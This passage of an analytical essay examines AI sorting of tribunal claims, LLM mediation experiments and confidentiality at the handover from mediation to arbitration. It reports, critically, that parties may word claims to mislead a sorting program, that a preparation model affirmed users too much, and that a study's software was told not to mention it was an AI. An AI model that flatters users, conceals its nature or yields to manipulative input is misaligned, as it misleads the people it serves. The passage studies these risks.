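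*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) adds an adversarial role for AI to the autonomous and assistive ones, with the choice among the three depending on a task's risk and complexity. In a contested claim, an adversarial program might argue against the magistrate's provisional view.

### Sorting without an answer key

Mozannar and Sontag's method learns from cases for which the designer knows both the expert's answer and the correct one. Correct answers are hard to get even for simple facts. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors by hand and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. Correct answers are even harder to get in disputes, because a tribunal will seldom find out for certain whether the roofer caused the leak.

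If the tribunal treats its magistrates' past decisions as correct, then magistrates never make mistakes by definition, and the tribunal can never use the rule to find a claim that the machine would decide better. In the 700 routine claims, a machine that errs in 4% would disagree with magistrates who err in 8% about 11% of the time, assuming that each claim has two possible outcomes and that their errors are independent. The tribunal would count every disagreement as a machine error and conclude that the machine was bad at routine claims, although it makes half as many mistakes as the magistrates.

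A better benchmark would come from several experienced magistrates who each decide a sample of old claims with plenty of time and without seeing the original result. This is expensive and won't reveal mistakes the magistrates share, but it would at least show some of the errors people made in the original decisions.

The tribunal needs the same sample to check the program's confidence. A program is well calibrated if it is right in about 96% of the claims where it is 96% confident. Designers can correct a badly calibrated program by comparing its past confidence with known outcomes, but the correction can go out of date. After a hailstorm, hundreds of claims might arrive about a kind of damage the program has rarely processed, and it might be as confident as before. If its error rate in the claims it classifies as routine rose above 8%, people would make fewer mistakes on those claims.

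### Claims that go to the wrong place

Sending 60 contested claims to the machine by mistake raises total errors from 64 to 71.8. That is well below the 92 that people would make alone, so sorting still helps even when a fair number of claims are misrouted. Sending 60 routine claims to people does less harm, adding 2.4 errors and $18,000 in unnecessary hearings.

Not every doubtful claim should go to a person. Suppose an error in the roofer's $8,000 claim costs the full $8,000. A hearing is worth $1,040 if the claim is really contested, but does $320 of harm if it is routine, because people are worse than the machine at routine claims. Since the hearing also costs the tribunal $300, it is worth holding only if the chance that the claim is contested is above about 46%.

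The estimate of 71.8 errors is probably too optimistic, however, because it assumes that the misrouted claims are typical contested ones. The program may well have misunderstood a contested claim that looks routine. If it gets half of those 60 claims wrong, the total rises to 86.8 errors, which removes most of the advantage over using people alone.

The need for a person may also appear only later. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* points out that a case that seems to need only mechanical analysis can end up needing a judge's conscience. The homeowner might miss the reply deadline because she is in hospital. To a sorting program, her silence looks the same as agreement that she owes the money. So does the silence of someone who never received notice of the claim, as happened to some respondents in British Columbia.

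A sorting system therefore needs a way to reassign claims after they are first sorted. The program could pass a claim to a person as soon as it detects something unexpected, and a person could confirm that respondents who have not replied received notice. The second precaution is probably more reliable, because a program that has misinterpreted a claim may not detect anything unexpected about it.

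### Steering a claim

The parties write the documents that the sorter reads, and a party who ought to lose may benefit from steering the claim to whichever decider is more likely to get it wrong. Suppose the roofer did cause the leak and deserves nothing. If errors are equally likely in both directions, he has a 25% chance of wrongly winning his $8,000 before the machine and a 12% chance before the magistrate, so getting the claim to the machine is worth $1,040 to him. A homeowner who plainly owes the money has the opposite incentive. She has an 8% chance of wrongly winning before the magistrate and only 4% before the machine, and she also gains time by waiting for a hearing.

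Both parties can influence how the case is sorted without lying. The roofer can describe it as a late payment and leave out the emails about the leak. The homeowner can raise a vague complaint about workmanship over an invoice she would otherwise have paid. A more technical party might try to find wording that misleads the program. Researchers have begun to study this last problem, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work from 2025 on making deferral systems robust against such attacks.

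Waiting for the homeowner's reply before sorting would deal with the roofer's omission, but only if she replies. Requiring a specific denial with some evidence would discourage vague complaints, but it would also disadvantage people without lawyers who have a good defence and explain it badly. Keeping the criteria secret would make them harder to exploit, but parties would not know why a machine decided their case. Even then, a debt collector who files thousands of claims can learn from experience which wording sends a case to a machine or a person, while the homeowner will probably be in the tribunal only once in her life.

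Fixed legal categories, such as claims with no reply or claims below a certain sum, are easier to explain and to challenge than a program's estimate for each case. They are also cruder, and claimants can get under a limit by asking for slightly less. They still seem better for a new system, because a tribunal can publish them and see when people start to exploit them.

### Small sums and ordinary cases

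The deferral rule makes it hard for small claims to reach a person. Suppose a tenant and her landlord disagree about a $900 deposit, and a hearing before a person costs $300. If the person would be 13 percentage points less likely to err than the machine, and an error costs $900, the hearing is worth $117, so the tenant does not get one under the rule. For a $500 claim, the machine would have to be 60 points more likely to err than the person to justify the hearing.

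But the tenant may need the $900 to rent her next flat, while the landlord may hardly notice it. If losing it wrongly would harm her as much as losing $3,000 would harm most people, the same rule gives her a hearing. A tribunal could ask parties about hardship, though many would exaggerate. Where courts already waive fees for people on low incomes, a waiver would be a reasonable sign that a small sum matters to the person who received it.

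A small claim can also raise a question that affects many other people, such as what a clause in a standard lease means. Wu hopes that judges freed from routine work will have more time to improve the rules, but judges can improve them only in the cases that reach them. A claim that raises an unusual point of law should therefore go to a person even when little money is at stake.

Sorting changes the kinds of cases magistrates practise on, which could change their error rate. The 12% rate in the example comes from magistrates who also hear routine claims. If they hear only contested claims, they may forget what an ordinary unpaid invoice looks like, and new magistrates will have no easy cases to learn on. Wu acknowledges a related objection from the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who argues that systems combining software and people can leave the people less skilled and less powerful.

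Their expectations may also become wrong. In the fact-checking experiment, about 65% of all statements were true, but only 57% of those sent to people without the AI's assessment were true. Agarwal and colleagues told the participants this. A magistrate who isn't told that her mix of cases has changed may go on assuming that most claimants are right, as they were when her list was full of claims for unpaid invoices.

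The tribunal could tell her, and it could also send a random 5% of the routine claims to magistrates. In the example, that means 35 hearings, which would cost $10,500 and add between one and two errors. If the program also decided those claims without showing the magistrates its answers, the tribunal could investigate every disagreement and find out whether the program is still better than the magistrates at routine claims.

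## The view that a machine can mediate with a human mediator in reserve

A sorting program has to decide on a claim's first day whether the claim needs a person. In mediation, a designer can postpone that choice by having software start the mediation and a human mediator take over if the talks go badly.

Supporters think that mediation can be automated further than adjudication because the parties have to agree to the result. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) points out that parties are free to disregard an automated mediator. The non-delegation rule also matters less, because a mediator has no decision to delegate. Many small disputes get no mediator, so without a program, angry parties are often left to write to each other without help.

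### What the veto doesn't protect

A veto protects a party only against settlements that are worse for them than refusing. Suppose a court would probably order the homeowner to pay $3,000, and going to court would cost each side $1,500 in fees and lost time. She should accept any settlement below $4,500, and the roofer should accept anything above $1,500. A program that was biased towards contractors could propose nearly $4,500 every time, and she would have no reason to refuse.

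The range gets wider when one side can't afford to go to court. If the homeowner would lose two weeks' pay and court would cost her $3,000, she should accept anything up to $6,000, twice what the court would order. A program built to reach agreements may push her hardest because she is the one who will give way. Sullivan, Shack and Henry, in *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR*, warn that AI gives power imbalances and biases new ways to enter a procedure.

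Human neutrals sometimes pressure people to settle too. Maricopa County Superior Court (2026), in Arizona, surveyed people who had attended settlement conferences run by temporary judges, and 88% of the responses reported no pressure from the judge to settle. About one in eight did not, and that rate is a fairer standard for a program than a mediator who never pressures anyone.

The veto may be useless between former partners. A woman whose ex-husband has hit her may accept his terms because she is afraid of what he will do if she refuses, and her messages may be short, polite and cooperative. Family mediators commonly ask each party in private about violence before any joint session, and sometimes decide not to mediate. A program that reads only the joint chat would probably count her quick agreement as a success. Disputes like this need a person at the start, because she may have signed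 by the time anything looks wrong in the chat.

A mediator also influences the settlement by choosing what to talk about. In one of Westermann and colleagues' test disputes, a camera had broken in the post. The human mediator told GPT-4 to ask for the camera's model, value and condition. GPT-4 did so, but it also wrote that the packaging was partly responsible, which amounts to taking the buyer's side. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) write in *MedAIting with the Mediators* that it is also difficult to align software with everyone in a mediation, because any choice will disadvantage some stakeholder and parties may act in bad faith.

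### LLMediator's three modes

LLMediator, an experimental chat platform from the University of Montreal, can run a mediation in three ways. In the first, a human mediator reads the parties' messages and writes the replies. In the second, the mediator presses a button and GPT-4 uses the last ten messages and any instructions from the mediator to draft a reply, which the mediator can edit or send as it is. In the third, GPT-4 sends its message straight to the parties.

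The second and third modes differ only in whether a person reads GPT-4's message before the parties do. In the camera dispute, that person could have deleted the remark about packaging.

Westermann and colleagues called the third mode purely experimental and wanted considerable study before anyone deployed it. They had in mind disputes too small to justify a mediator's fee, or places with too few mediators. In those disputes nobody is waiting to take over, which fits poorly with the idea of a human mediator in reserve. They acknowledge that the second mode also relies on an untested assumption, that checking a draft takes a mediator less time than writing one.

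*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o with people on 50 invented disputes, each four messages long. The model and a human annotator each chose up to three of 13 kinds of intervention, such as encouraging the parties to exchange information or suggesting a break. Each then wrote a message, and the model based its message on the kinds the person had chosen. Other people compared the results without knowing whether the model or a person had produced them.

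The paper reports that the model's choice of intervention was at least as good as the person's in 62% of disputes, but that figure includes nine ties. The evaluators preferred the model's choice in 22 disputes and the person's in 19, which is hardly a difference. The model did much better at writing messages. Evaluators preferred its message in 60% of disputes and thought it at least as good in 84%. They tended to mark the human annotators down for assigning blame or dictating a solution, as when one told a party that he "must delete the picture".

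The annotators were the paper's co-authors. None of the people who wrote or judged the messages was a trained mediator or a native English speaker, so the model's fluency may have had a large effect on the results. The intervention always came after the fourth message, so the study could not test whether a model can identify when not to intervene. Both papers are now out of date because current models are far better than GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

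### When a model chooses to step in

Hale, Kim and colleagues studied timing in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (March 2026). They used KODIS, a public collection of role-played disputes between a buyer and a seller. The buyer thinks he ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey and got a generic one, the seller says the listing was never for anything else, and each has posted a bad review of the other.

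GPT-4 read 1,782 of these disputes one exchange at a time and, at each point, rated the need for a mediator from one to ten without access to the outcome. The ratings were a fairly good guide to which disputes were in trouble. They averaged 5.51 in disputes that ended without a deal and 3.16 in those that settled, a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations. They also rose by 0.76 points for every standard-deviation increase in the frustration that the parties later reported.

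To test the content of GPT-4's messages as well, the researchers asked novices recruited online to read KODIS disputes and step in where they thought it would help. They then picked 20 disputes in which both GPT-4 and a novice had stepped in, and 106 other people compared the two interventions blind. Of these, 71 preferred GPT-4's and 35 preferred the novice's. On a ten-point scale, raters gave GPT-4's messages 7.39 for making a settlement more likely, against 6.33 for the novices' messages, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The difference in ratings for timing was smaller, at 7.66 to 6.96.

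These disputes were already over, so nobody could answer the mediator. Choosing only disputes in which both the model and the human had stepped in also left out those in which the model interrupted needlessly or stayed silent when it should have spoken.

Hale and colleagues then collected 98 live disputes with a novice human mediator in the chat. The novices didn't obviously help. Disputes settled 81% of the time when the novice stepped in and 77% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Afterwards, GPT-4o read the same disputes without the mediator's messages and marked where it would have spoken. In the half of the disputes where the novice's timing was closest to the model's, 11% ended without a deal, compared with 29% in the other half.

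The link between matching the model's timing and having fewer failures is weak evidence that the model has better timing, because it fell short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.08) and calm disputes might explain it. In a calm dispute, neither the novice nor the model sees any reason to speak, so their timing matches perfectly, and the dispute would probably have settled anyway. Novices who stepped in for the same reasons as the model also had significantly fewer failures. Calm disputes can't explain that result, because the researchers excluded disputes in which the novice stayed silent. However, GPT-4o never wrote to any of these disputants.

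### An AI mediator, a novice or nobody

Hale and Gratch put a model into live disputes with human sellers. They used the KODIS jersey dispute and had GPT-4o play every buyer, partly to create enough conflict to mediate.

| | AI mediator | Novice mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended without a deal | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Interventions per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | none |
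| Share of openings used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | none |

The AI group had the fewest failures, but chance could easily have produced the differences (*p* = 0.53). Even if AI mediators beat novices by 10.7 percentage points, an experiment would need roughly 340 disputes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. So nobody yet knows whether the software helps more people settle.

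The evidence on emotion is firmer. GPT-4.1 scored the sellers' messages just before and after each intervention. The average score for anger, fear and sadness combined fell from 0.24 to 0.18 with the AI mediator, on a scale from zero to one, or about 0.3 standard deviations. It did not fall significantly with the novices or without a mediator. For the group without a mediator, the researchers compared messages around the points at which the model would have spoken. Positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14 with the AI, but the three groups did not differ significantly on this.

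GPT-4.1's scores agreed moderately with human raters on anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all on sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03), so the result is mainly about anger. Less anger is also not necessarily better. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators said they encourage people to express emotion freely. A seller who calms down may be ready to bargain, or he may have given up explaining why he is upset.

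To measure joint gains, the researchers had each human seller divide 100 points among the issues according to how much each one mattered, and gave the AI buyer fixed priorities. They then added up both sides' points from the deal. The more their priorities differed, the more they could gain by trading, for example a refund for the removal of a review. For each standard deviation of extra room to trade, the joint score rose by 0.37 standard deviations more with an AI mediator than with a novice, which just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.056). The effect was significant for the sellers' own points (0.39, *p* = 0.04) but not for the buyer's (0.27, *p* = 0.16). Failed talks counted as zero points, so a higher score could come from better deals or from more of them.

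Both kinds of mediator could see the two sides' priorities on screen. A real mediator has to coax these out of people who have good reasons to hide them, and a trained mediator is presumably much better at this than a novice. The disputants typed in strict turns, so the mediator could not hear their tone of voice and no one could interrupt.

The sellers were also role-playing for a bonus of at most $3, and they got no bonus if they walked away. The homeowner can go to court, and a mediator might talk her into a settlement worse than she would get there. The experiment can't test for that, because refusing to settle was worth nothing to the sellers. It also didn't test the handover from machine to person that this view proposes, because each dispute had the same mediator throughout.

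### Harder disputes than a refund

In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as mediators in simulated disputes from eight fields, with another model playing the disputants. They based their 40 scenarios on real conflicts and kept only those that had failed to settle three times without a mediator. They then varied the scenarios, for instance by making the disputants more excitable or adding a third disputant, which gave 4,800 mediated disputes.

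The best mediator, GPT-5.4-mini, closed 34.4% of the gap between what the parties agreed on alone and full agreement. The eight models averaged 41.3% for sales and similar transactions, 19.0% for legal disputes and 16.6% for disputes inside organisations. KODIS is about a sale, so good results on it probably overstate how well software would handle a workplace grievance. Every model did worse when both parties were quick to anger or out to win.

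Some of the quickest mediators were among the least useful. Solar-Pro-3 nearly always intervened soon after agreement slipped, but it closed only 19.9% of the gap. The best time to intervene also depended on the dispute. Early messages helped most when parties were angry or stubborn, while later ones, such as summaries, helped more when there were three parties or a long history.

Most of the eight models were small or open ones, far weaker than today's best, so the scores are probably out of date. The differences between fields may last longer, but the disputants were simulated, so neither the scores nor the differences are certain to hold for real disputants.

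### When to call the person

Most research on timing is about when a mediator should speak. LLMediator's designers listed four possible triggers for an automatic message: a period of silence, a heated exchange, a fixed number of messages or a party's request. They implemented only the request. *ProMediate* (2025) tells its model that it should ideally step in every five to seven turns. *CC-Mediation* (2026), which deals with disputes across cultures, has a simple mediator choose a single moment to speak, with a warning that an early message misses the disagreement and a late one lets it harden.

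The software should need stronger evidence to call a human mediator than to send a message itself. An unnecessary message wastes a few seconds, while an unnecessary call wastes a mediator's time, though missing a real problem can be much worse than either. Once the software has tried to help, it also has evidence of whether its attempts worked. Anger that keeps rising after two calming messages is a better reason to call a mediator than one rude reply.

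| Reason to call a person | What software can look for | What it may miss or misread |
|---|---|---|
| Impasse | Offers that stop moving, repeated arguments, days of silence | A party who is quiet because he is taking advice |
| Rising anger | Insults, threats, messages that score as angrier than earlier ones | Polite hostility, or friends who swear at each other |
| Coercion | Threats, sudden one-sided concessions, private answers that contradict the chat | Anything said outside the platform |
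| A request | A button, or a message asking for a person | A party who does not know that she can ask |
| A legal question | Questions about rights, deadlines or whether a term is enforceable | A right that neither party has heard of |

Impasse and anger are the most studied reasons for a human mediator to step in. By 2012, Woolf and Murray were designing a dashboard to show human facilitators when disputants were in trouble (*Computational Predictors in Online Social Deliberations*). Branting, McLeod and colleagues (2022), in *A computational model of facilitation in online dispute resolution*, built a system to detect cases that need a facilitator's immediate attention, for example because the parties have gone quiet or started to fight. The system, trained on past messages from a court's online platform, also picks standard replies for the facilitator to send.

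To detect inflammatory messages, LLMediator's designers chose to search for rude words and to let senders ask for help with their wording. They also considered using a general program for detecting emotion, training their own classifier and having a language model check every message. A word search would miss a veiled threat such as "I know where your daughter goes to school". A language model is much better at catching such threats, and the expense and delay that worried the designers in 2023 are smaller problems now.

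The KODIS figures give a rough idea of how often such a system would call a mediator. About one KODIS dispute in five ends without a deal, so 1,000 disputes would include about 200 failures. If the service called a person whenever GPT-4's average rating was above 4.3, and the ratings followed a bell curve, it would catch about 150 of the 200 failures but also call someone to about 190 disputes that would have settled anyway. More than half the calls would be unnecessary, although mediators would still attend only a third of all disputes. A live system would do worse at first, because it would have to act before seeing the whole conversation. A newer model might well do better.

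**Coercion** is harder, and none of these experiments tested whether software can detect it. The most promising method is probably to ask each party about it privately, before the talks and again before anyone signs, as family mediators already do. If an answer is worrying, the software should bring in a person without announcing it in the joint chat, because the other party may guess who said something. How much of a private answer the software may pass on is also a difficult question.

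The system doesn't need to detect **a request** for the human mediator if the parties can make it with a visible button. Either party should be able to press the button without giving a reason or getting the other's consent, much as either side of an eBay dispute can ask for a decision.

A legal question may need someone other than the mediator. Software can explain what a limitation period is if the homeowner asks. But if she asks whether $4,000 is a good deal for her, neither the software nor a human mediator can properly advise her, because a mediator has to stay neutral. The software should then pause the talks and tell her where she can get advice.

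*Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) recommends that an AI mediator offer its help and let the participants accept, postpone or dismiss it. It also recommends that the software make clear when it moves from summarizing to advising. Optional help suits student teams, and it would suit the roofer and the homeowner when they are merely stuck. It would be a bad rule when one party is coercing the other, because the coercive party could dismiss the help.

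### Preparing the parties

A mediator can also plan the handover by having software talk to each party before the first session. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), Bergen and Kraus built a system that asks a party about their priorities, limits and view of the other side, then writes a report for the human mediator. They cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% had no substantive talks before the first session in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases.

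Thirty-eight students prepared for a quarrel between flatmates about chores, guests and noise. For eight to ten minutes, 20 of them talked to the software, which ran on GPT-4o, and the other 18 talked to professional mediators. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose significantly in both groups. The software also estimated the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.95 for the professionals.

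But it agreed with people too much. About 37% of its messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 19% of the professionals' messages. Students who had talked to the software rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (up 0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who had seen a professional rated them as less important (down 0.36). If the roofer and the homeowner both prepared with software like this, they might both come to the human mediator surer that they were right.

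Bergen and Kraus then told the software to challenge vague answers and ask about backup plans. In a test with 22 new students, affirming messages fell to 17%. The students' trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly, and the results don't show whether they also became more flexible. The software had instructions not to mention in its introduction that it was an AI, though it had to admit this if asked, and a real service could hardly leave this out. No mediator has yet used the reports in a joint session, so their value to the person taking over is unknown.

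### The mediator who borrows a machine

Control can also pass from a human mediator to a machine and back. *AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, describes how Myer Sankary, an experienced mediator, did this in a lease dispute. The landlord wanted $550,000, and the guarantor would pay no more than $120,000. Sankary asked ChatGPT for a figure and, without revealing it, asked both sides to accept it if they could not settle. Both agreed. They went back to bargaining and settled at $270,000, close to ChatGPT's figure of $275,000.

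The $275,000 figure is exactly half of what the landlord wanted, and a person could have come up with it too, though Colorado Lawyer's *Embracing the Inevitable* (2024) treats the match as impressive. The agreement is more interesting because the parties gave up their veto by promising to accept a number they had not seen. For a while, that made ChatGPT closer to an arbitrator than to a mediator's assistant. The arrangement worked because neither side wanted to find out what the number was. If they had failed to settle, Sankary could not easily have taken back control.

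Most mediators who use AI use it almost entirely to prepare, according to Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion*. Employment mediators in Southern California, who may have several cases a day, have it summarize the parties' briefs, and others have it draft a mediator's proposal from anonymized facts. The person who described this had not spoken to anyone who used it during a mediation, between private meetings with the parties. She also warned that even a summary can anchor a mediator to the program's first account of the case.

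Santa Clara Law's *Presentation on AI and Mediation* (2026) reports some use of AI during sessions, mostly in breaks. Mediators use it to check the tone of a message, draft the settlement agreement or suggest a range of likely settlements. Some have it write two awards, one in favour of each side, to use in the mediation. This seems a good use, because each party can read how they might lose, and two opposite drafts are less likely to anchor anyone than a single forecast.

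The magazine of the American Arbitration Association, which itself sells AI tools, has also published a favourable account by two lawyers. In *AI in the Mediation Room*, Meeder and Crews (2026) describe a construction mediation in which the mediator used AI-assisted tools, and argue that such tools keep the talks focused on the parties' own data and legal positions. In *AI mediator*, Chan, the director of an arbitration centre in Hong Kong, would leave documents and scheduling to software and keep people in charge of the critical moments. He notes that a program called Smartsettle ONE settled a three-month-old British dispute over £2,000 in under an hour in 2019, but that the parties had only one sum to agree on.

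Colorado Lawyer advises mediators to compare the program's solutions with ones reached without it. They should write down their own options first, for the same reason that an arbitrator should form a view before reading a machine's draft.

Some mediators have tried AI and stopped. The Santa Clara slides quote one with 25 years of practice, who wrote, "I am resolved to remain an Analogue Mediator".

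The slides give loss of skill as one reason, because mediators who let a program do the thinking put in less mental effort. Mediators kept in reserve would also lose practice because the software would handle the easy disputes, just as magistrates might if they heard only contested claims.

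## What information may cross the handover

By the time software passes a dispute to a person, it may have collected documents, offers and private admissions, and generated inferences about both sides. Passing on very little leaves the new neutral without background, so the parties have to explain their cases again. But if the software passes on everything, an arbitrator may learn what settlement each side would privately accept before hearing the case.

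Suppose a mediation program talks to the roofer and the homeowner in caucus, where neither learns what the other says. He says he would take $5,000. She says she would pay $6,000, and admits that a branch fell on the roof after he had finished. In the open talks, each still holds out for a better deal, and the talks fail. An arbitrator now has to decide who owes what.

### One person who mediates and then decides

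This problem arose long before software was involved, in med-arb, where one person first mediates and then, if the talks fail, decides the case as arbitrator. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Single-Neutral Dual-Role Processes*, parties choose it because they already trust the neutral and don't want to pay a second one to learn the case. But in a private caucus with the mediator, a party can say something false about the other, who never gets to answer it. Parties are also likely to admit less if they know the mediator may later decide the case, which makes the mediation less useful.

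Silberberg (2019), in *Workable or Worrisome*, quotes a warning from cognitive psychology that what the neutral heard enters her thinking even when she believes she has set it aside.

Experiments with sitting American judges support this. Researchers asked them to set damages for a teacher who had lost an arm in a road accident. Judges who learned that he had demanded $10 million in failed settlement talks awarded $2.2 million on average, while those who had heard no figure awarded $808,000. In a second comparison, judges who learned of a $175,000 demand awarded $612,000 on average, while those who had heard no figure awarded $1.4 million. The materials had reminded the judges that they could not use the settlement talks as evidence. The medians differed in the same directions but by much less, at $1 million with the demand and $700,000 without it in the first comparison, and $500,000 and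 $600,000 in the second.

Private admissions also affected judges' decisions. In a contract case, some judges heard a recording in which the claimant admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for the term he was suing over. Of the judges who heard this and ruled it privileged, 29% found for him, compared with 56% of those who had not heard it. These were short hypothetical cases, and a judge with a full file might be better at ignoring such evidence. Still, an arbitrator who knew about the branch would probably find it hard to forget.

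Mediators could also misuse a link to the decision-maker. Ron Kelly's *Crafting ADR Law and Policy* treats preventing coercion as a guiding principle, because a mediator could force an agreement by threatening to give the judge a bad report about a party. A mediator who will also decide the case can exert the same pressure without making a threat.

### The usual safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to have someone other than the mediator decide the case. Sussman's *Developing an Effective Med Arb Arb Med Process* describes one such arrangement, in which the mediator and the arbitrator both hear the parties' open presentations and the mediator then handles the settlement talks alone. If the talks fail, the arbitrator already knows the case but nothing the parties told the mediator in confidence. The drawback is that the parties pay two people.

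Parties who want only one neutral can ban caucuses or require her to share whatever she hears in them, but both rules discourage candour. The parties can also have her write the award first and seal it, to be opened only if mediation fails. What she hears in caucuses then can't influence the award, but the parties pay for a whole arbitration before anyone tries to settle.

Sussman also describes last-offer arbitration, in which each side proposes a ruling and the neutral must pick one. The neutral then can't award the $5,000 she knows the roofer would take unless one side proposes it, though knowing about the branch could still influence her choice.

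Hong Kong relies on disclosure, which works better for facts than for offers. The *Hong Kong Arbitration Ordinance* (Lexmea) requires an arbitrator who has mediated without success to tell all the other parties any confidential information she considers material before the arbitration resumes. The roofer would hear about the branch and could use that information. But the arbitrator might reasonably not disclose his own $5,000 limit, because it has no bearing on who caused the leak. The experiments suggest that such figures still affect awards.

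The remaining safeguard is consent. Since July 2025, the dispute-resolution body CPR has let a mediator become the arbitrator only if all parties ask jointly in writing, give informed consent and waive any challenge based on the earlier role. The mediator must also believe the parties are sophisticated enough to understand the risks. The American Arbitration Association offers a model waiver in which the parties give up their right to a decision based only on what the arbitrator heard with both sides present. Two construction companies with lawyers might sensibly sign this, but the homeowner probably shouldn't. A careful mediator might refuse to let her, because CPR requires the mediator to judge whether she understands the risks.

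### Whether a program can forget

Software could make the two-neutral arrangement much cheaper, because a program would run the caucuses and the parties would pay only one human, the arbitrator. This works only if the arbitrator's file contains the open part of the case and nothing from the private part.

Bergen and Kraus's preparation system shows how much a briefing could contain. It scores each user on 11 parameters, including emotional state and whether the person is cooperative or competitive. Its report for the human mediator covers the person's interests, emotional themes and the points to focus on. Bergen and Kraus warn that the report may misrepresent a party's interests. A mediator can find such a mistake by talking to the party, but an arbitrator given the same report might believe it, and the homeowner would never know what it said about her.

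The confidences can also reach the award without any person reading them. This can happen when one company supplies both the mediation program and the tool that drafts awards, and both search the same case folder.

Erasing a program's memory can work better than asking a person to forget. A language model doesn't carry a conversation into a new session unless the surrounding system stores the text and supplies it again, or the provider trains the model on it. If the drafting tool starts a new session with only the open file, it has no information about the branch. The provider has to cut off saved notes, search indexes and preference scores as well as the chat, because they can carry the same information.

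However, a new person also brings fresh judgment, which an erased program does not. If the model misread a photograph during the mediation, it will quite likely misread it again after its memory is erased. The roofer may also have noticed which of his arguments the mediation program took up, and can put those first. Using a different company's model for the draft would help with both problems, although models trained on similar material may share some mistakes.

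Information can also cross from one case to another. Colorado Lawyer suggests that AI may keep confidences better than people do, but also advises mediators to give their tools the outcomes of earlier disputes and facts about the parties. A roofer with ten past disputes might then face a program with data showing that he usually settles for 60% of his invoice. So a provider should also keep cases separate, which is harder if the tool is supposed to improve with use.

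### How a party could check

The homeowner can't verify that a provider has deleted something, because a copy could exist elsewhere. It is more practical for the provider to show what the drafting tool received. The provider could log every document and instruction given to the tool and release the log to both sides with the award. Both sides would still have to trust that the log was complete.

An independent tester could check for leaks as the researchers tested the judges, by running the same open file many times and changing only the roofer's private limit, to $3,000 in half the runs and $7,000 in the other half. If the average draft award differs between the halves, the private limit is leaking. If awards vary from run to run with a standard deviation of $600, about 140 runs in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a $200 difference. Nobody could put a human arbitrator through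 the same case 280 times. However, the test covers only the version of the system tested, and it would not detect a mistake by the staff who set up the homeowner's own case.

Immediate deletion would also destroy evidence that a party may need. CIArb's *Confidentiality in Mediation* (2007) tells human mediators to return their records, or to keep them secure until nobody needs them for the mediation and then destroy them. If the homeowner had settled and later said the program had bullied her into it, the transcript would be her best evidence. It seems better to have someone other than the provider keep a sealed copy until the time for challenges has passed.

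### When the mediator is not an individual

American mediation laws protect these confidences, but their drafters had human mediators in mind. The Illinois General Assembly's *Prohibited mediator reports*, section 7 of the state's Uniform Mediation Act, bars a mediator from giving an assessment or recommendation to anyone who may rule on the dispute. The mediator may disclose whether the mediation took place, who attended and whether the parties settled, and may disclose more only under narrow exceptions for matters such as abuse. A court or arbitrator may not consider a report that breaks this rule. According to the drafters' notes in the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Enact the Uniform Mediation Act*, the rule prohibits disclosure, whereas a privilege only gives someone the right to refuse to provide evidence.

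But the Illinois General Assembly's *Definitions* describes a mediator as "an individual who conducts a mediation". The act uses "person" where it includes companies, so "individual" presumably means a human being. On that reading, section 7 does not stop a program that mediates alone from sending the arbitrator a report. The parties' privilege might not apply either, because the act defines mediation as a process in which a mediator helps the parties. The Connecticut General Assembly's bill, the *Connecticut Uniform Mediation Act* (2025), uses the same definition of a mediator.

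A provider could reply that the act covers mediation "provided by a person that holds itself out as providing mediation" (LegalFix's *Uniform Mediation Act*, which reproduces the Illinois text). That person can be a company. This argument may persuade a court, but it would be safer to put a named human mediator in charge and have her use the program as a tool. The parties should also get the provider to promise in writing not to pass anything to a decision-maker, although their contract can't create a privilege that binds other courts.

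Section 1121 of California's Evidence Code has broader wording. It says that neither a mediator "nor anyone else" may give a court the mediator's assessment unless all the parties agree, as quoted in Thurman Arnold's *Want Information About Divorce and Family Mediation?*. That would apply to a company forwarding a report, if a court accepts that a program's assessment counts as the mediator's.

A human mediator who uses a chatbot may lose the legal protection for confidences by sharing them with its provider. Kelly (2026), in *Does a Mediator Blow Privilege By Using AI?*, considers a mediator who uploads confidential material so that a chatbot can produce a timeline. He thinks the timeline is protected in a non-criminal case in a California court, because the state excludes mediation communications from evidence as a matter of public policy and sharing them doesn't waive that exclusion. He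 warns that in states that rely on a privilege instead, a judge might find that the upload waived it if the chatbot's terms let the company review the material, train on it or disclose it.

His warning follows *US v Heppner*, a federal criminal case from February 2026. The defendant had put case documents into Claude and sent the results to his lawyer, and the court rejected his claim of attorney-client privilege. The Illinois act gives mediators a better argument than Heppner had, because it preserves the mediation privilege unless all the parties expressly waive it. But Kelly, who helped shape the uniform act, says courts have regularly found waiver by conduct under privilege-based laws, so a mediator would be unwise to rely on the Illinois wording.

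### What belongs in the file

Which information should cross the handover depends on the powers of whoever takes over the dispute. A human mediator can't impose an outcome, so passing private information to her does less damage than passing it to an arbitrator.

| Contents | If a human mediator takes over | If an arbitrator or judge takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Documents both sides have exchanged | Pass | Pass |
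| Agreed facts | Pass | Pass once both sides have seen and signed them |
| Machine summary | Pass with both sides' sight | Pass with both sides' sight, if made only from the open file |
| Predicted outcome | Stays behind | Stays behind |
| Offers | Open offers pass; a private limit needs that party's permission | Stay behind |
| Emotional signals | Safety warnings pass; scores stay behind | Stay behind |

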